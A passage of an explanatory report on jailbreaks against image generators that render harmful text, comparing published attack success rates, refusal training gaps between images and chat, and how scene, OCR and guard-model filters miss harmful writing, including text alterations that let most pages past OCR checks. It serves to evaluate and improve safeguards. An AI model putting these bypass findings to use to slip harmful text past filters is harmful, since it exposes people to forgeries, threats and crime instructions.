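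These results also limit how large the modality gap could be. When asked for a written answer, Nano Banana 2 produced harmful text for 30% of the AdvBench requests and 25% of the MaliciousInstruct requests. Even if a chat assistant had refused all of them, the gap would have been at most 30 percentage points on AdvBench and 25 on MaliciousInstruct. Neither team sent these requests to a chat assistant, so the true gap could be much smaller. These limits also depend on GPT-4o's standard and on this selection of requests, and the preview version in the pilot may have behaved differently. GPT-Image-2 fulfilled none of the plain requests, so it could not have been more permissive than a chat assistant on them.

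### Why the two sets of results don't line up

Nano Banana Pro is the only generator that both teams tested. Its success rate on AdvBench was 12% in one study and 26% in the other. Part of the difference could be chance, because Ying and colleagues used only 50 AdvBench requests. Their 26% represents 13 successes, which is consistent with a true rate from about 16% to 40%.

The judges also applied different standards. GPT-5 might give a vague but clearly ill-intentioned paragraph a 3, which counts as a failure. GPT-4o had to answer yes or no and might accept the same paragraph. Both teams checked their judge against people and reported agreement of over 95% for GPT-5 and 92.5% for GPT-4o. This suggests that each judge applied its own study's standard fairly well, but the standards still differed. Google may also have changed the model or its filters between the tests without changing the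 model's name.

For these reasons, the table doesn't work as a ranking. But the drop from GPT Image 1.5 to GPT-Image-2 is harder to dismiss. GPT-Image-2's zero scores suggest that it refused every request, in which case a more lenient judge would have had no pictures to accept. The requests were different, but OpenAI probably became stricter about plain requests of this kind.

### Failure rates for image and text output

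*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, March 2026) compared image and text output for a wider range of models. The benchmark has 6,802 test cases across seven tasks, four that produce images and three that produce text. Three judge models scored every response, and the team averaged their scores.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is between text prompts that ask for a picture and text prompts that ask for writing. GPT-5 failed on 26.4% of the picture prompts and 6.2% of the writing prompts. For Gemini 2.5, the rates were 44.0% and 36.4%. Of the 12 models that could do both tasks, 11 failed more often on pictures. The exception, Nexus-GEN, failed on 42.6% of the picture prompts and 43.1% of the writing prompts.

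GPT-5 had similar results on the other tasks. It failed 29.0% to 34.8% of the time on tasks that involved editing or combining pictures, and 5.5% and 12.7% of the time on the two that asked for text about an uploaded image. Averaged over all the tasks, the open-weight models Nexus-GEN, UniWorld-V1 and OmniGen2 failed more often in text than in images, though OmniGen2's gap was only about a point.

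Their picture averages are low mainly because they seldom produced anything harmful when asked to combine two images or edit one over several turns. These tasks may be too hard for them. Lee and colleagues warn that a model can get a good safety score by failing to follow instructions.

Although UniSAFE covers many more models than the pilot, it doesn't isolate the effect of the output format either. Lee and colleagues describe a "shared-target" design, in which several tasks lead to the same harmful result. But they wrote 781 targets for pictures and a separate 1,226 for text, so the design is better suited to comparing the four picture tasks with each other, or the three text tasks with each other, than to comparing pictures with text.

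The categories differ as well. One of the seven picture categories covers copyright, trademarks and the use of people's likenesses. It makes up a seventh of the picture score and has no counterpart among the nine text categories. The Gemini 2.5 results also come from two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana, made the pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text.

UniSAFE placed each harmful element in an ordinary-looking context so that simple filters wouldn't reject the prompt at once. Few of its picture tests are about writing. Some subcategories cover forged documents and instructions that enable crimes, but most of the others cover things a viewer would see, such as injuries or nudity. UniSAFE makes it more believable that AI systems enforce their rules less strictly in pictures than in chat, but it has no separate result for a harmful page of text inside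 a picture.

### Why a refusal may not carry over

Models learn to refuse by training on examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. If most of those examples ask for an answer in text, the training may have less effect when the user asks for a poster or a notice. The companies don't publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check this.

Refusals of text and picture requests also come from different parts of the system. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 usually wrote out a refusal when it turned down a request for text. For pictures, neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 wrote a refusal, and every refusal came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request or returned an error. Lee and colleagues suggest that additional filters on image generation may be responsible. If so, whether a harmful picture appears can depend much more on the provider's filters than on what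 the model has learned to refuse in chat. This probably varies between products, since OpenAI found that chat refusals prevented some unsafe pictures in GPT-4o.

Knowledge may not carry over between images and text either. In *Modal Aphasia* (October 2025), Aerni, Swanson and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The descriptions got about 45% of the checked details wrong or left them out, compared with about 6% for the drawings. They named the effect after aphasia, the medical term for an inability to produce or understand language.

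They found the same effect in two small open-weight models that they had trained to draw fictional people by name. The models drew the faces accurately but did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same people's hair or eye colour. The training had changed only the language part of each model, so the knowledge that the models couldn't put into words was in the part that writes text.

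Aerni and colleagues then tested whether a similar split could weaken a safeguard, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for prohibited content. They worked with Janus-Pro, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it in two stages:

1. They used 50 photographs to teach the model to draw feet in response to a rare expression, one with fewer than ten results on Google.
2. They trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet, using 110 of these requests and 110 harmless ones. This stage contained no pictures. The model learned to write either a refusal or a sentence of agreement followed by a marker that starts the drawing.

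The trained models refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word, but only 24% of those that used the rare expression. Refusal training had affected whether the models started a picture, but they could still draw feet. When the researchers inserted the marker themselves, which skipped the point where the model could refuse, the model drew feet.

This is weak evidence about commercial generators. The model is small, it had no filters around it, and the researchers had planted the link between the rare expression and the pictures. They trained only three copies, and the results varied a lot. The copies refused the rare expression 24% of the time on average, but two never refused it, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time.

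The experiment also compares two ways of asking for a picture, rather than comparing pictures with chat answers. A text-only chatbot might fail in much the same way if someone used a phrase that its refusal training hadn't covered.

A company may try to keep a model from learning to draw something by removing training pictures whose captions mention it, but Aerni and colleagues point out that this misses pictures with uninformative captions. The same could happen with pictures of writing. If the caption of a photograph of a threatening letter mentions only an envelope on a doormat, a search of the captions would leave the photograph in the training set.

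Harmful text in an image is in one respect easier for a native image generator to refuse than a picture of feet, because the harm is in the words, which the model can process as language. What it learned about refusing in chat may therefore apply more readily. This should help more with text the model copies than with text it composes, which may not exist yet when the model decides whether to refuse.

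## How often do deliberate attempts succeed?

In published tests, deliberate attempts to get harmful text past a generator's safeguards succeed most of the time. In April 2026, Ying and colleagues reported success rates from 42% to 91% on seven generators, averaging 65.57%. In July, Xie and colleagues reported 91% to 97% on four commercial generators. Both teams disguised harmful requests and used software to revise them. These rates apply to determined people with some technical skill and don't measure how often ordinary users see harmful text.

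In the table, the second set is MaliciousInstruct for Ying and colleagues and StrongREJECT for Xie and colleagues.

| Generator | Tested by | AdvBench | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | Ying and colleagues | 42% | 53% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | Ying and colleagues | 44% | 58% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Ying and colleagues | 62% | 62% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Ying and colleagues | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen-Image | Ying and colleagues | 62% | 71% |
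| Seedream 4.5 | Ying and colleagues | 76% | 77% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | Ying and colleagues | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Xie and colleagues | 95% | 97% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Xie and colleagues | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen-Image-2 | Xie and colleagues | 93% | 94% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | Xie and colleagues | 91% | 93% |

GPT-Image-2 showed the largest difference between plain and disguised requests. It fulfilled none of the plain requests but eventually fulfilled nearly all of the disguised ones. A generator's results on plain requests are therefore a poor predictor of its results under deliberate attack.

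### How much effort it took

Much of the success came on the first try. On MaliciousInstruct, Ying and colleagues succeeded 52% of the time with Nano Banana Pro and 59% with Qwen-Image before any revision, compared with 21% and 25% for plain requests. Two rounds of revision raised the rates to 68% and 71%, and further rounds added little. On GPT-Image-2, Xie and colleagues succeeded with 62% of AdvBench requests without revision and 95% with it.

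Xie and colleagues sent an average of 2.41 image queries per harmful request across the four generators. The average cost on GPT-Image-2 was under $0.04. At that price, charging for each image won't deter many people.

The attacker doesn't need an especially capable AI model either. Ying and colleagues tried several other language models for writing the disguised requests, and the success rate on Nano Banana Pro stayed between 62% and 70%. With a small open-weight model of 8 billion parameters, it was about 63%.

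Xie and colleagues also ran eight older attack methods in the July tests. The best had an average success rate of 81% across the four generators, though it needed about 13 rounds of revision, compared with about 3 for the new method. High success rates on these generators therefore don't depend on a single new method. In the April study, no older method averaged more than about 35%, but that study didn't include the one that did best in July.

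### How precise are the percentages?

Ying and colleagues used only 50 AdvBench requests, so chance has a large effect on those results. On Nano Banana 2, 31 of the 50 attempts succeeded, or 62%. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent attempts, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors in each direction. With a small correction for the sample size, it runs from about 48% to 74%. For Nano Banana Pro on MaliciousInstruct, 68 successes in 100 attempts give an interval of about 58% to 76%.

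These intervals are too wide to tell from the April results whether Nano Banana 2 is safer than Nano Banana Pro, or whether GPT Image 1 is safer than GPT Image 1.5. Larger differences can still be detected. Across the two request sets combined, GPT Image 1 failed on 74 of 150 requests and HunyuanImage-3.0 failed on 132. Their intervals, 41% to 57% and 82% to 92%, are far apart.

These intervals only account for chance. They don't cover mistakes by the judge model, or the possibility that the requests differ from what real attackers would ask for.

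### Why Nano Banana Pro scored 70% in one study and 96% in the other

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two results for Nano Banana Pro. If Xie and colleagues used 100 AdvBench requests, the interval for their 96% is about 90% to 98%, while the interval for Ying and colleagues' 70% is about 56% to 81%. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Ying and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
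|---|---|---|
| Success on AdvBench | 70% | 96% |
| Success on second set | 68% | 95% |
| Published | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Judge model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| What counted as success | Text that matches the request and is harmful | At least 4 out of 5 for severity and usability |
| Requests | 50 from AdvBench, 100 from MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench and StrongREJECT, apparently 100 each |
| Query budget | Two rounds of revision | Revision until success or a set limit |

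The higher rate in July probably isn't due to a more lenient judge. GPT-5 counted fewer successes than GPT-4o on plain requests to the same generator, so the July standard was, if anything, stricter. Both teams also ran the same older attack method on Nano Banana Pro. It succeeded on 30% of AdvBench requests in April and 27% in July, which are fairly close results for two separate tests.

A larger query budget probably doesn't explain the gap by itself, since Ying and colleagues gained little after two rounds. Google may also have changed its filters between the tests. The most likely explanation is that the July attack was better, in which case 70% was never the upper limit for this generator. The same may be true of the 42% for GPT Image 1.

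### Reusing a request on another generator

Xie and colleagues also took the disguised AdvBench requests they had developed for one generator and sent them unchanged to the other three. Each row shows the generator they developed the requests for, and each column shows where they tried them next:

| Developed for | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana Pro | Qwen-Image-2 | Seedream 5.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
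| GPT-Image-2 | – | 81% | 73% | 76% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 66% | – | 81% | 74% |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 68% | 76% | – | 83% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 57% | 72% | 78% | – |

Requests developed on one generator have an average success rate of 74% on others, about 20 points below their rate on the original generators. Someone given a working request may therefore have a good chance of using it elsewhere, without any software or skill. A company can also be exposed to attacks that someone developed on a competitor's product, where its own staff could not notice the failed attempts.

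Attempts succeeded least often against GPT-Image-2, at 57% to 68%, compared with 72% to 83% for the other three generators. The main results don't show this difference because enough revision raised the success rate above 90% for all four.

It isn't clear how much of the 20-point drop comes from changing generators. Image generators are partly random, so a request that works once may fail the next time on the same system. Xie and colleagues don't report success rates for requests reused on the same generator. If those rates were around 80%, switching to another company's generator would explain very little of the drop.

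### How far to trust the judge models

Ying and colleagues reported 92.5% agreement between GPT-4o's verdicts and the majority view of three volunteers, who independently assessed a random subset of the pictures. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85.

Those are good figures, but Ying and colleagues don't give the size of the subset. The smallest sample that gives exactly 92.5% is 40 pictures, and with so few, the true agreement could be from about 80% to 97%.

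Judges do worse in some related work. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) covers attacks that use a picture to make a model give harmful text answers. Its judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.594, although an audit found that the errors didn't change the paper's conclusions. If a fifth of the verdicts in an image study were wrong, all in the same direction, the success rate would be off by 20 percentage points, but errors in both directions would partly cancel out.

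A separate weakness of Xie and colleagues' design is that GPT-5 appears to have both guided the revisions and judged the final result. The search stopped as soon as a picture scored 4, so each extra picture gave GPT-5 another chance to pass one by mistake. Ying and colleagues avoided this problem by using one model to guide revisions and another to judge success.

This flaw probably inflates the July results by a few points, but it can't account for most of them. If GPT-5 wrongly counted 5% of harmless pictures as successes, then with 2.4 pictures per request, about 12% of requests would appear to succeed even if the attack never worked. The reused requests also offer some reassurance, because they succeeded 57% to 83% of the time even though nobody had revised them in response to scores on the new generator.

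The exact threshold doesn't seem to matter much for GPT-Image-2. Its average score on AdvBench was 4.65, including the 5% of requests that failed. If GPT-5 gave only whole-number scores, at least 70% of requests must have received a 5 and would count as successes under even the strictest threshold.

Neither study's success rate measures whether the text is factually correct, so an image of confidently worded but useless instructions could count as a success in either.

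### Requests written for chatbots, sent through an API

Li and colleagues note that safety benchmarks rarely cover rendered text. Both teams borrowed their requests from tests of language models, such as MaliciousInstruct, which covers sabotage, theft and defamation. These sets are useful for comparing systems, but nobody designed them to match what criminals want in a picture. Forged receipts and fake official notices may be more common in practice, and success rates for them could be quite different.

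Ying and colleagues tested only English text, and the success rate could be higher or lower in other languages. A generator that draws Hindi or Arabic badly may produce unreadable text, which would lower the rate, but filters may also work less well in those languages, which would raise it.

Both teams used the generators through APIs. In ChatGPT, chat refusals may stop some attempts, as they did for about a third of the failures on human attacks in OpenAI's GPT-4o tests, and repeated attempts may get an account suspended. The API results are therefore more likely to overstate than understate what someone could get from a consumer app. But even if chat refusals work as well against these disguised requests as they did in OpenAI's tests, cutting a 95% success rate by a third would still leave it at about 63%.

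For open-weight models, by contrast, the measured success rates are probably too low for people who run the models at home. Ying and colleagues also used the official APIs for Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage-3.0, and the companies could have applied filters there that home users can leave out.

### Other estimates

Two other studies tested some of the same generators, but neither repeated the April or July attack. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026), from May, used a different method to send 100 harmful requests to Nano Banana Pro, GPT-Image-2 and an older open-weight generator, Stable Diffusion XL. Its rates aren't specific to rendered text because it counts harmful images of all kinds, including nudity and gore.

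Its results also contradict each other. The abstract gives success rates of 83% for Nano Banana Pro and 67% for GPT-Image-2, while the full results in the appendix give 69% and 56%. For Stable Diffusion XL, the figure is 100% in the abstract, 88% in the appendix, and 65.9% in another table. Until somebody explains the differences, these figures support little more than the claim that attacks often work.

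Raising the query budget from two attempts per request to eight increased the success rate from 38% to 69% on Nano Banana Pro and from 26% to 56% on GPT-Image-2, according to the appendix.

The other study, *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), sent the same 669 requests to 11 generators and didn't revise them after a refusal. The requests were for pictures such as diagrams, fake records and simulated app screens, each with a clear harmful purpose. On average, the generators refused only 2.45% of them. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%.

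Three judge models scored how fully each image carried out the harmful request, on a scale of 1 to 5. About 95% of the images from GPT Image 2 averaged above 4, compared with 86% for Nano Banana Pro and 38% for Seedream 5.0 Lite. Zhu and colleagues found that the scores agreed strongly with human ratings of 300 images, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94.

Most of the difference between the low rate for Seedream 5.0 Lite and the 91% to 93% that Xie and colleagues found may come from the threshold. Xie and colleagues counted a score of 4 as a success, while Seedream's rate includes only scores above 4. Seedream's average score was 4.37, which is only possible if most of the pictures that didn't score above 4 scored exactly 4 or very close to it. The two studies scored slightly different things, but whether a 4 counts as a success can change a rate from below 40% to over 90%.

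FVH-Bench is useful outside evidence that generators rarely refuse detailed requests of this kind. It is weaker evidence about text that generators compose themselves, because the requests specify much of what the picture should contain and the generator may copy some of the harmful wording. Generators that followed instructions more closely also tended to receive higher harm scores, so GPT Image 2's high rate partly reflects how well it draws.

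### Have the companies fixed it?

Mukhopadhyay notified the relevant safety teams before submitting the paper but had not confirmed any fixes by the time of writing. A company can quickly block particular requests once it has seen them, but that wouldn't necessarily stop software that keeps writing new ones. To test a fix properly, researchers would need to resend the old requests and rerun the whole attack on the updated system.

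None of these four studies tested ChatGPT Images 2.5, ChatGPT Images 2.6 or Nano Banana 2.1. OpenAI reports failure rates of about 1% to 2% for its two newer versions, but these rates come from fixed sets of prompts, so they don't show how often those versions would fail against an attacker who keeps revising a request for harmful text.

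## Do image filters read the words in a picture?

Many image filters don't read the words in a picture. A filter that looks for unsafe scenes will usually pass a photo of a noticeboard, whatever is written on it. Filters that extract the words first do much better. In a July 2026 test, one of them caught 91% of harmful pages with an ordinary layout, but as few as 19% when the researchers changed how the text looked. Vision-language models can read and judge a page in one step, but a guard model of this kind stopped almost nothing in an April test, probably because its training concentrated on scenes.

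### Filters for scenes

The simplest output filter is an image classifier. People label thousands of pictures as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns which visual patterns go with each label. It then scores each new picture for categories such as nudity or violence, and the company blocks the picture if a score passes a threshold. If the labels describe only the scenes, the classifier doesn't learn what any writing in the pictures means.

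Even when they judge scenes rather than words, image filters detect some kinds of risk better than others. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety benchmark for image generators, a widely available filter did well on pornographic pictures but less well on other kinds of risk.

Many filters start from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and turns text into another list of the same length. Its training brings the two lists closer together when the text is the picture's caption. A filter can then compare any picture with any phrase, without needing labelled examples for each phrase.

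Stable Diffusion, an open-weight generator, came with a filter of this kind but no documentation for it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code of version 1.4 what the filter does:

1. CLIP turns the finished picture into an embedding *v*.
2. The filter compares *v* with 17 stored embeddings, *c*₁ to *c*₁₇. Each comes from a phrase that describes a sensitive concept.
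3. For each concept it calculates the cosine similarity, *v* · *cᵢ* / (|*v*| |*cᵢ*|), which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. If the similarity to any concept is above that concept's threshold, the filter discards the picture.

When a picture is close to a concept on a separate "special care" list, the filter becomes stricter by lowering the thresholds for the other 17 concepts.

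None of these steps extracts a word, but the filter can notice some words because of how CLIP learned. Captions on the web often repeat the writing in the picture, as Liu and colleagues found in their sample of web images. A shop banner that reads "summer sale" may have the caption "summer sale banner", and CLIP can match the two by recognising the lettering, whatever else the picture shows. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) gives this explanation in its title.

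As a result, the embedding of a picture of a sign with a sexual word on it can be close to the stored embedding for a sexual concept, even if a cartoon panda is holding the sign. This falls far short of reading, because the filter computes only one similarity score per concept for the whole picture. A single word in large letters probably changes that score much more than a sentence in small print. Words that resemble none of the stored concepts don't count, and a forged invoice may contain only such words.

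### Filters that extract the words

In an OCR filter, OCR software finds the areas of the picture that contain writing, recognises the characters and joins them into a string. A text classifier then scores the string, much as it would score a chat message. This appeals to companies because they can reuse the classifier and rules they already have for chat.

An error in either stage can let a harmful picture through. Suppose OCR delivers usable text for a share *r* of harmful pictures, and the classifier flags a share *c* of the harmful texts it receives. If the classifier never flags garbled text, the filter catches

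*r* × *c*

of the harmful pictures. With 90% for each stage, that is only 81%.

The classifier also receives the words without the picture. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "yellow fever", which names a disease in a picture of a hospital but can be a crude remark about sexual preferences next to people of a particular ethnic group. None of the text classifiers tested in the paper flagged the phrase.

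### Models that read and judge together

A vision-language model can read the words in a picture and judge the picture in one step. The filter gives the model the picture and a written policy, and the model outputs a decision on whether the picture breaks the policy, often with a category and a reason. Because the model processes the words and the scene together, it can in principle tell the two uses of "yellow fever" apart. OpenAI's safety reasoning model works this way.

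A model that can read the words in a picture won't necessarily flag them when they're harmful. A model that learned to flag gore and nudity might transcribe a page of threats perfectly when asked, but still label the picture safe because nothing in the scene is objectionable. Its training examples and the policy it receives have to cover writing too.

### Single offensive words

Kumar and colleagues tested scene filters and an OCR filter on the same pictures in February 2025. They put offensive words into 218 harmless prompt templates, such as a panda holding a sign or a photographer in a printed T-shirt, and gave the prompts to five generators. The test covers the simplest form of copied text, usually a single word or short phrase.

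The table shows the share of pictures that each of three filters flagged. The first is a classifier for unsafe scenes, and the second is the Stable Diffusion filter. The third combines EasyOCR, an OCR program, with Detoxify, a classifier for toxic text.

| Generator | Scene classifier | Stable Diffusion filter | OCR plus Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16% | 46% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14% | 33% | 76% |
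| Infinity | 10% | 31% | 65% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6% | 34% | 61% |
| SDXL | 7% | 27% | 50% |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the Stable Diffusion filter's results to CLIP, and the pattern across generators fits that explanation. The filter flagged the most pictures from FLUX, which spelled best, and the fewest from SDXL, which spelled worst. If the filter were reacting to the scenes, spelling should make no difference. But the table doesn't show how often it flagged the same scenes with harmless words, so some of the 46% could be false alarms.

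The OCR filter missed 9% of the FLUX pictures. Detoxify flagged all the words when it received them directly, so the misses can't be due to leniency about the words themselves. In the formula above, *c* is 100%, so *r* must be 91%. FLUX may have misspelled the word, EasyOCR may have misread it, or extra lettering elsewhere in the picture may have lowered the toxicity score.

These errors hinder people far less than they hinder the software. Kumar and colleagues show pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 in which a person can easily recognise the insult, although the text extracted from them scored below 0.1 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

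The perfect score for Detoxify is less impressive than it looks, because Kumar and colleagues used Detoxify to choose the words. They started with a list of 2,954 English slurs and kept only the 437 that it scored above 0.9. If they had tested the whole list and blocked only words above the same threshold, Detoxify would have flagged 437 of 2,954, or 14.8%. Assuming that FLUX drew the other words as well and EasyOCR read them as well, the complete filter would have caught

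0.91 × 0.148 ≈ 0.13

or about 13% of the pictures. This is a harsh test. A lower threshold would catch more, and some words on the list are probably inoffensive in most contexts. Even so, a company that improved its OCR from 91% to 100% would gain almost nothing here, while a better text classifier could gain a great deal.

The 50% bypass rate for SDXL has a different problem, which is that many of its pictures probably contained no readable insult. On a scale where 100 means that the extracted characters exactly match the requested word, SDXL averaged about 43 and FLUX about 97. Suppose a person could read the insult in 60 of 100 SDXL pictures, and the filter flagged 50 of those 60 and none of the others. The filter would have missed 10 of the 60 harmful pictures, a bypass rate of 17%. Dividing all 50 unflagged pictures by 100 gives 50% instead, because it counts the 40 unreadable pictures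 as bypasses.

Kumar and colleagues didn't have people count the readable insults, so the real bypass rates are unknown. They are probably lower than the table suggests, especially for generators that spell badly. Better spelling should also help OCR filters, since cleaner letters are easier for both people and software to read.

### Whole pages of text

OCR errors matter less in a page of instructions or a threatening letter than in a one-word sign, because the remaining words still convey the meaning. If the software misreads 5% of words, it misreads a one-word sign 5% of the time, but it still reads about 95 words of a 100-word page correctly.

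In July, Xie and colleagues tested several filters on disguised requests and on the pictures GPT-Image-2 produced from them. The figures below are bypass rates, so lower is better.

| Filter | What it checks | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Prompt | 95% |
| Perplexity filter | Prompt | 96% |
| CLIP filter | Picture | 95% |
| Q16 | Picture | 78% |
| OCR plus Llama Guard, ordinary layout | Words in the picture | 9% |
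| OCR plus Llama Guard, altered presentation | Words in the picture | Up to 81% |

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that a language model rates as improbable, so it catches gibberish but not fluent sentences. Q16 is a general detector of inappropriate pictures. Llama Guard is a text classifier that developers use to screen chat messages. The OCR program was again EasyOCR.

The CLIP filter caught 5% of these pictures, while the CLIP-based Stable Diffusion filter caught 46% of FLUX's one-word signs. The two filters may differ in other ways, but the content alone could explain much of the gap, since CLIP can detect something like a slur in large letters, while a page of procedural text may contain no single word that stands out.

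Q16 caught slightly more of the harmful samples, 22%, but it also blocked 7% of harmless ones, compared with 1% for the CLIP filter. These rates would make Q16 impractical for a consumer product. If a service produced a million pictures, 1,000 of them containing harmful writing, Q16 would block 220 of the harmful pictures and nearly 70,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 320 blocked pictures would be harmful.

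OCR with Llama Guard caught 91% of the pictures with an ordinary layout. Xie and colleagues had already screened the prompts with Llama Guard and used only those that passed, so that check alone would have blocked none of these pictures. This is strong evidence that when a generator composes the text itself, the finished picture needs to be checked.

Ying and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 2 did very little to stop disguised prompts, lowering their success rate on Qwen-Image only from 71% to 69%.

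Text copied from the prompt, by contrast, is easier to catch in the prompt than in the picture. Detoxify flagged every insult in Kumar and colleagues' prompts, but at most 91% of them after a generator had drawn the words and OCR had read them back. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* also reports that risks are generally easier to identify in the prompt. Its keyword filter did well, which suggests that many of its prompts named the harmful content openly. A company that wants to catch both kinds of text has to check both the prompt and the picture.

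GPT-Image-2 had returned the pictures in the July test through the API, so they had passed whatever checks OpenAI ran there. Yet free software flagged about nine in ten of those with an ordinary layout. Either OpenAI's checks didn't read the words thoroughly, or they applied a more permissive standard than Llama Guard's. The test doesn't show which, and it doesn't cover the newer versions of ChatGPT Images.

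### When the presentation changes

Xie and colleagues altered the text's appearance in four ways that left it readable to people. The OCR filter's bypass rate rose from 9% to more than 60%, and to 81% for the worst alteration. The weak point was EasyOCR, because Llama Guard can't flag words that EasyOCR fails to read.

Xie and colleagues reported a 95% success rate for GPT-Image-2. If that rate applies to every layout, running an OCR filter on the generator's output would cut the success rate of the whole attack to about 9% for ordinary pages (0.95 × 0.09), but only to about 77% for the worst alteration (0.95 × 0.81). The filter is therefore much more useful against people who don't expect it than against people who have studied it.

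How much the alterations matter depends on what the picture is for. A forged letter has to look like a normal letter, so a fraudster can't change its appearance much. Instructions can be altered more, because they only have to be readable to the person who asked for them. OCR should therefore read forgeries more reliably, but the text classifier may then find nothing wrong, because a fake invoice can consist entirely of polite, ordinary sentences.

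### A guard model that could read but rarely objected

In April, Ying and colleagues tested LlavaGuard, an open guard model built on a vision-language model. Their attack succeeded on 68% of the 100 MaliciousInstruct requests sent to Nano Banana Pro without LlavaGuard, and on 65% when LlavaGuard checked the pictures. If the same pictures were used both times, LlavaGuard stopped three of the 68 successful attacks, a bypass rate of about 96%. With so few requests, the difference could also be chance.

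Ying and colleagues say this is because filters such as LlavaGuard are meant to detect objectionable scenes, and a picture of a harmful page in an ordinary room doesn't contain one. LlavaGuard did much better in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026), where it caught 47% of pictures whose harm came from a combination of harmless elements.

Some vision-language models can recognise harmful writing in a picture, so LlavaGuard's result doesn't hold for all of them. In the April study, a picture counted as a success only if GPT-4o, itself a vision-language model, had read it and recognised it as harmful. GPT-5 played the same role in July.

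The judges did have an easier task than a filter, because they could compare the picture with the original harmful request. A filter may have only a disguised prompt to go with the picture, and it has to avoid blocking thousands of harmless posters. It also has to answer quickly, which favours smaller models. It is an open question how well GPT-5 would do under those conditions, but its reading ability is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

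### What moderation services judge in pictures

A developer who builds an app around an image generator can add a separate moderation service, which scores text or pictures and leaves the developer to decide how the app responds. How useful the service is against harmful writing depends on whether it can read the words in a picture and which categories of harm it checks pictures for.

OpenAI offers a free image filter, omni-moderation-latest. As of August 2026, OpenAI's guide to the model lists 13 categories, but only six work on pictures: three for self-harm, two for violence and one for sexual content. The other seven, which include hate, harassment and instructions for crimes, work only on text. If a developer sends a picture by itself, the service returns a score of 0 for all seven.

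A developer could easily misread that zero as a clean result. The guide gives "how to shoplift" as an example of a phrase in the illicit advice category. A poster with that title would score 0 in the category if the developer sent it as a picture, however detailed its advice. The response does include a field listing the kinds of input each score applies to, so a careful developer can tell an unsupported category from a clean result. The developer can also run OCR first and send the extracted words as text, so that the filter scores the missing categories too.

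OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (September 2024) announced picture support for the same six categories and said the company was working to add more. Nearly two years later, the guide still listed six.

Poor reading probably isn't the reason, because OpenAI built the service on GPT-4o, which Ying and colleagues used to transcribe their pictures. It's unclear from the guide whether writing inside a picture affects the six scores that do apply. Its worked example is a frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. None of this describes ChatGPT's filters, which have their own models and policies.

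Microsoft is more explicit about writing in images. *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a plain image check that gives severity levels for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. Microsoft also has a multimodal check. As of June 2026, the company said this check analyses the picture, any text in it, and any text the developer submits with it. In a post about how the service works, Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks for a sign or banner with offensive language, and says the service can detect the words with OCR and refuse to display the picture.

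The developer must specify in each request whether to use OCR. In July 2025, Microsoft's documentation gave a limit of 1,000 characters per picture, roughly 150 to 200 English words. That is enough for a poster or a short letter, but a company that handles long documents would need its own OCR. The multimodal check uses the same four harm categories as the plain one. None of them clearly covers a forged notice or advice on tax fraud, so the service could read such a page correctly and still have no category for it.

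### How the services did in a test

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares OpenAI's moderation service with Amazon Rekognition and ShieldGemma, an open guard model from Google. The comparison used 1,500 pictures from five open-weight generators, and at least four people rated each picture. The table gives recall, the share of harmful pictures that each system flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

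| Category | OpenAI | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 68.6% | 63.4% | 37.2% |
| Sexual content | 30.4% | 70.7% | 20.1% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 64.9% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% | 6.8% | 56.0% |

Writing is most likely to matter in the hate speech category. OpenAI's 4.3% there is expected because, according to its guide, the service doesn't score pictures for hate. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used its highest score in any category instead. Rekognition flagged very few hateful pictures, but every picture it flagged was hateful.

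ShieldGemma caught hateful pictures much better but raised many false alarms. Going by the percentages in the study, people rated about 240 of the 1,500 pictures as hateful. ShieldGemma flagged more than half of these, but its roughly 610 flagged pictures also included well over a third of those without hate speech. Some of these false alarms were violent or sexual pictures, because ShieldGemma has no hate category either and the team again used its highest score.

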